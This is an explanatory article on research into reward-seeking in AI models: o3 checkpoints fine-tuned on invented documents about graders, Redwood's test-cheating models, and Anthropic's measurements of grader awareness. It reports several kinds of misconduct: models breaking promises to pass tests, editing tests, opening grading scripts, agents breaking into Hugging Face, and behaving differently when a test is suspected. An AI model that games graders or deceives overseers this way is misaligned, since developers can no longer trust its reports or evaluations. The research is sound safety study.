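The team applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 training run, none of which had received safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions, and tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets included a temptation, such as falsifying a compliance report or disabling a monitor, but the team scored only the style of the code.

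On average, the grader's advantage over users, leadership and EU law grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps among the other three changed much less, so the late checkpoint hadn't simply become more responsive to every preference it read about. But the growth was uneven. The table gives the estimated probability that the grader's advantage was larger at the late checkpoint.

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
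| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short Python tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 17% | 89% | 100% |
| Programming exercises | 66% | 81% | 60% |
| Average of all 14 sets | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The team doesn't know why the increase was weaker on some tasks. Those tasks may prompt less reward-seeking, or the models may recall the documents less often while doing them. The probabilities account only for random variation in the sampled answers. All four checkpoints come from one training run, and another run might have gone differently.

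A more serious worry is that the late checkpoint might be better at using what it had learned from the documents, which would widen the gap even if both checkpoints favoured the grader equally. Later checkpoints did mention the invented preferences more often in their reasoning. On the ten added sets of tasks, the share of the longest stretches of reasoning that mentioned them rose from about 1 to 11 per cent.

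Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The grader's advantage over each rival still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7 per cent in each case. But this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added sets, and none on several. Better recall probably explains part of the trend, but there is too little data to estimate how much.

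The team also considered whether stronger programmers might connect coding with graders more readily than with users or executives. They haven't run a fair test of this, which would compare the grader with something even closer to coding, such as Python's official style guide.

### Breaking a promise

Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model needs a file-editing tool to complete its work, but its supervisor will grant access only if it promises never to use the tool. It can keep the promise and admit that it couldn't finish, or break the promise and pass the tests. Before the test, one copy of each checkpoint learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

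| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward finishing | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Believing that graders wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one.

Before any of this teaching, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at a rate close to 87 per cent. Teaching it that graders reward finishing therefore changed little, presumably because it already assumed this. Nearly all the change came from teaching it that graders reward honesty. A tester who saw only the copy taught that graders reward honesty would have concluded that the model usually kept the promise.

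The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either kind of teaching than before. The researchers suspect that training on thousands of documents about honesty made both copies more honest, which is another reason to compare the copies with each other. The documents described situations much like this test, so the result doesn't show how far the effect extends to unfamiliar ones. The effect appeared again in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report.

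Højmark and colleagues quote a transcript in which the late checkpoint writes that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considers admitting that it can't finish and whether the grader would pass that answer, and concludes that the unit tests would fail. It then makes the promise and breaks it. They picked this transcript by hand, so it illustrates the behaviour but doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

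### After training that rewarded cheating

Redwood Research gave the team versions of gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 that had been trained on coding tasks where any solution that passed the tests earned reward. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests.

On short Python tasks, the team measured how strongly each model's use of comprehensions followed the grader, averaged over the three rival authorities. This measure rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected the gpt-oss model more strongly and that this model reasoned more openly about reward.

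The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests can't explain why the cheating models also changed how they wrote loops. This is some of the study's best evidence for a tendency that extends beyond test editing. The results for Kimi are weaker. On the promise task, its gap shrank or became negative, with wide uncertainty. The documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company.

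Højmark and colleagues cite work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can make it misbehave more widely.

### What the gap leaves open

The o3 checkpoints adapted their style after reading about the grader, without being rewarded for the change. This is evidence against the view that they had learned only a bundle of habits, which would have needed further training to change.

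When a gpt-oss or Kimi model favored an authority on one coding style, it tended to favor that authority on the others, as it would if one preference lay behind all three. But this doesn't show that the models had a single drive, because each correlation rests on three comparisons, and all of them concern code and the same fictional grader. A model could have one such tendency for programming and another for mathematics. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting. They suggest that a model might rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary conversation and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

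The measure also can't separate a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that pleases graders to protect some other aim. In the online discussion of the odd-and-even test, one participant argued that a schemer wouldn't follow such an obvious hint, since getting caught would invite developers to retrain it. The reply was that a model with no safety training had little reason to expect punishment, and might correctly judge that nobody would retrain it heavily over a number. The late checkpoint's reasoning was also so convoluted that it could support nearly any reading of its motives. The reply is persuasive enough that following the hint doesn't rule out scheming.

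The experiments also don't show how the tendency formed. The team tested only four checkpoints, the earliest already some way into reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear whether simpler habits, such as looking for tests or guessing what they check, spread first. The results are consistent with simpler habits spreading first, but they fit equally well if the tendency came from pretraining and reinforcement learning only amplified it.

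It is also uncertain how much of the tendency survives in released models. The o3 that OpenAI released followed the odd-and-even hint less often than the late checkpoint, apparently because of later safety training. One participant in the discussion thought this training had mostly worked for the right reasons, while another thought the model had partly learned to recognise tests for cheating. There is evidence that the released o3 still sometimes cheats and sometimes behaves differently when it suspects a test, which suggests that the training didn't remove the problem completely.

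### Thoughts about graders in Claude models

Researchers can also look for reward-seeking in what models write and do, without changing the models' beliefs. Højmark and colleagues ran early and late o3 checkpoints on tests designed to provoke reward-seeking. The checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of attempts and acted to satisfy them in 39 to 42 per cent, so some cases seem not to show up in the written reasoning. Some o3 checkpoints also searched for grading scripts and opened them. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026, the evaluation group METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

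Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes similar reasoning early in training, on tasks that never mentioned grading. In one, the model had to write a social media post without hashtags, and it listed what a grader would probably check. In another, the user wanted a lesson scheduled for a date that had already passed, and the model guessed that the grader's clock might be behind instead of asking about the date. Anthropic saw no clear instances of such explicit reasoning in the final model, but was concerned that an early version seemed to care more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding.

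Anthropic also searched for reasoning about graders that didn't appear in the model's output. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions. Researchers applied the tool at fifty random points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes, and a second model judged whether the descriptions concerned a grader. In about 5 per cent of episodes, the descriptions concerned a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned grading. In 0.5 per cent, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader, though this figure includes episodes whose prompts did mention grading. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic doesn't consider these rates precise.

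Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, compares coding tasks in training where a model could more easily exploit an AI grader with the other coding tasks. Awareness of the grader was much more common in the more exploitable tasks, and signs of exploitation appeared almost only there. Both became more common during training, though most of the increase was in passive awareness that a grader existed. Anthropic studied a somewhat different version of the model and isn't sure that the final one developed in the same way.

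The researchers then tested whether these thoughts affected behaviour. They compared the network's activity on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" with its activity on versions that added that the code would be graded, or that the assistant was exploiting an AI judge. They took the difference as the pattern for grader awareness and weakened it while the model worked. As a control, they did the same with a pattern from comparing phrases about a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

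Weakening grader awareness made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, and announce that it was following instructions. It also lowered the model's reward for its behaviour on these tasks, most of all when the researchers weakened the pattern for exploiting a judge through style. So thoughts about the grader helped produce what the grader rewarded, but they mostly affected presentation and changed the solutions little. Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour, and it didn't test whether strengthening the pattern would make the model more exploitative.

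Grader awareness was low when Anthropic's staff used the model for coding, which suggests that something about the training tasks prompts it. When the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, the presentation habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. The habits must therefore also depend on other features of the training prompts. A model with both a sense of what graders want and habits tied to familiar kinds of task would behave this way.
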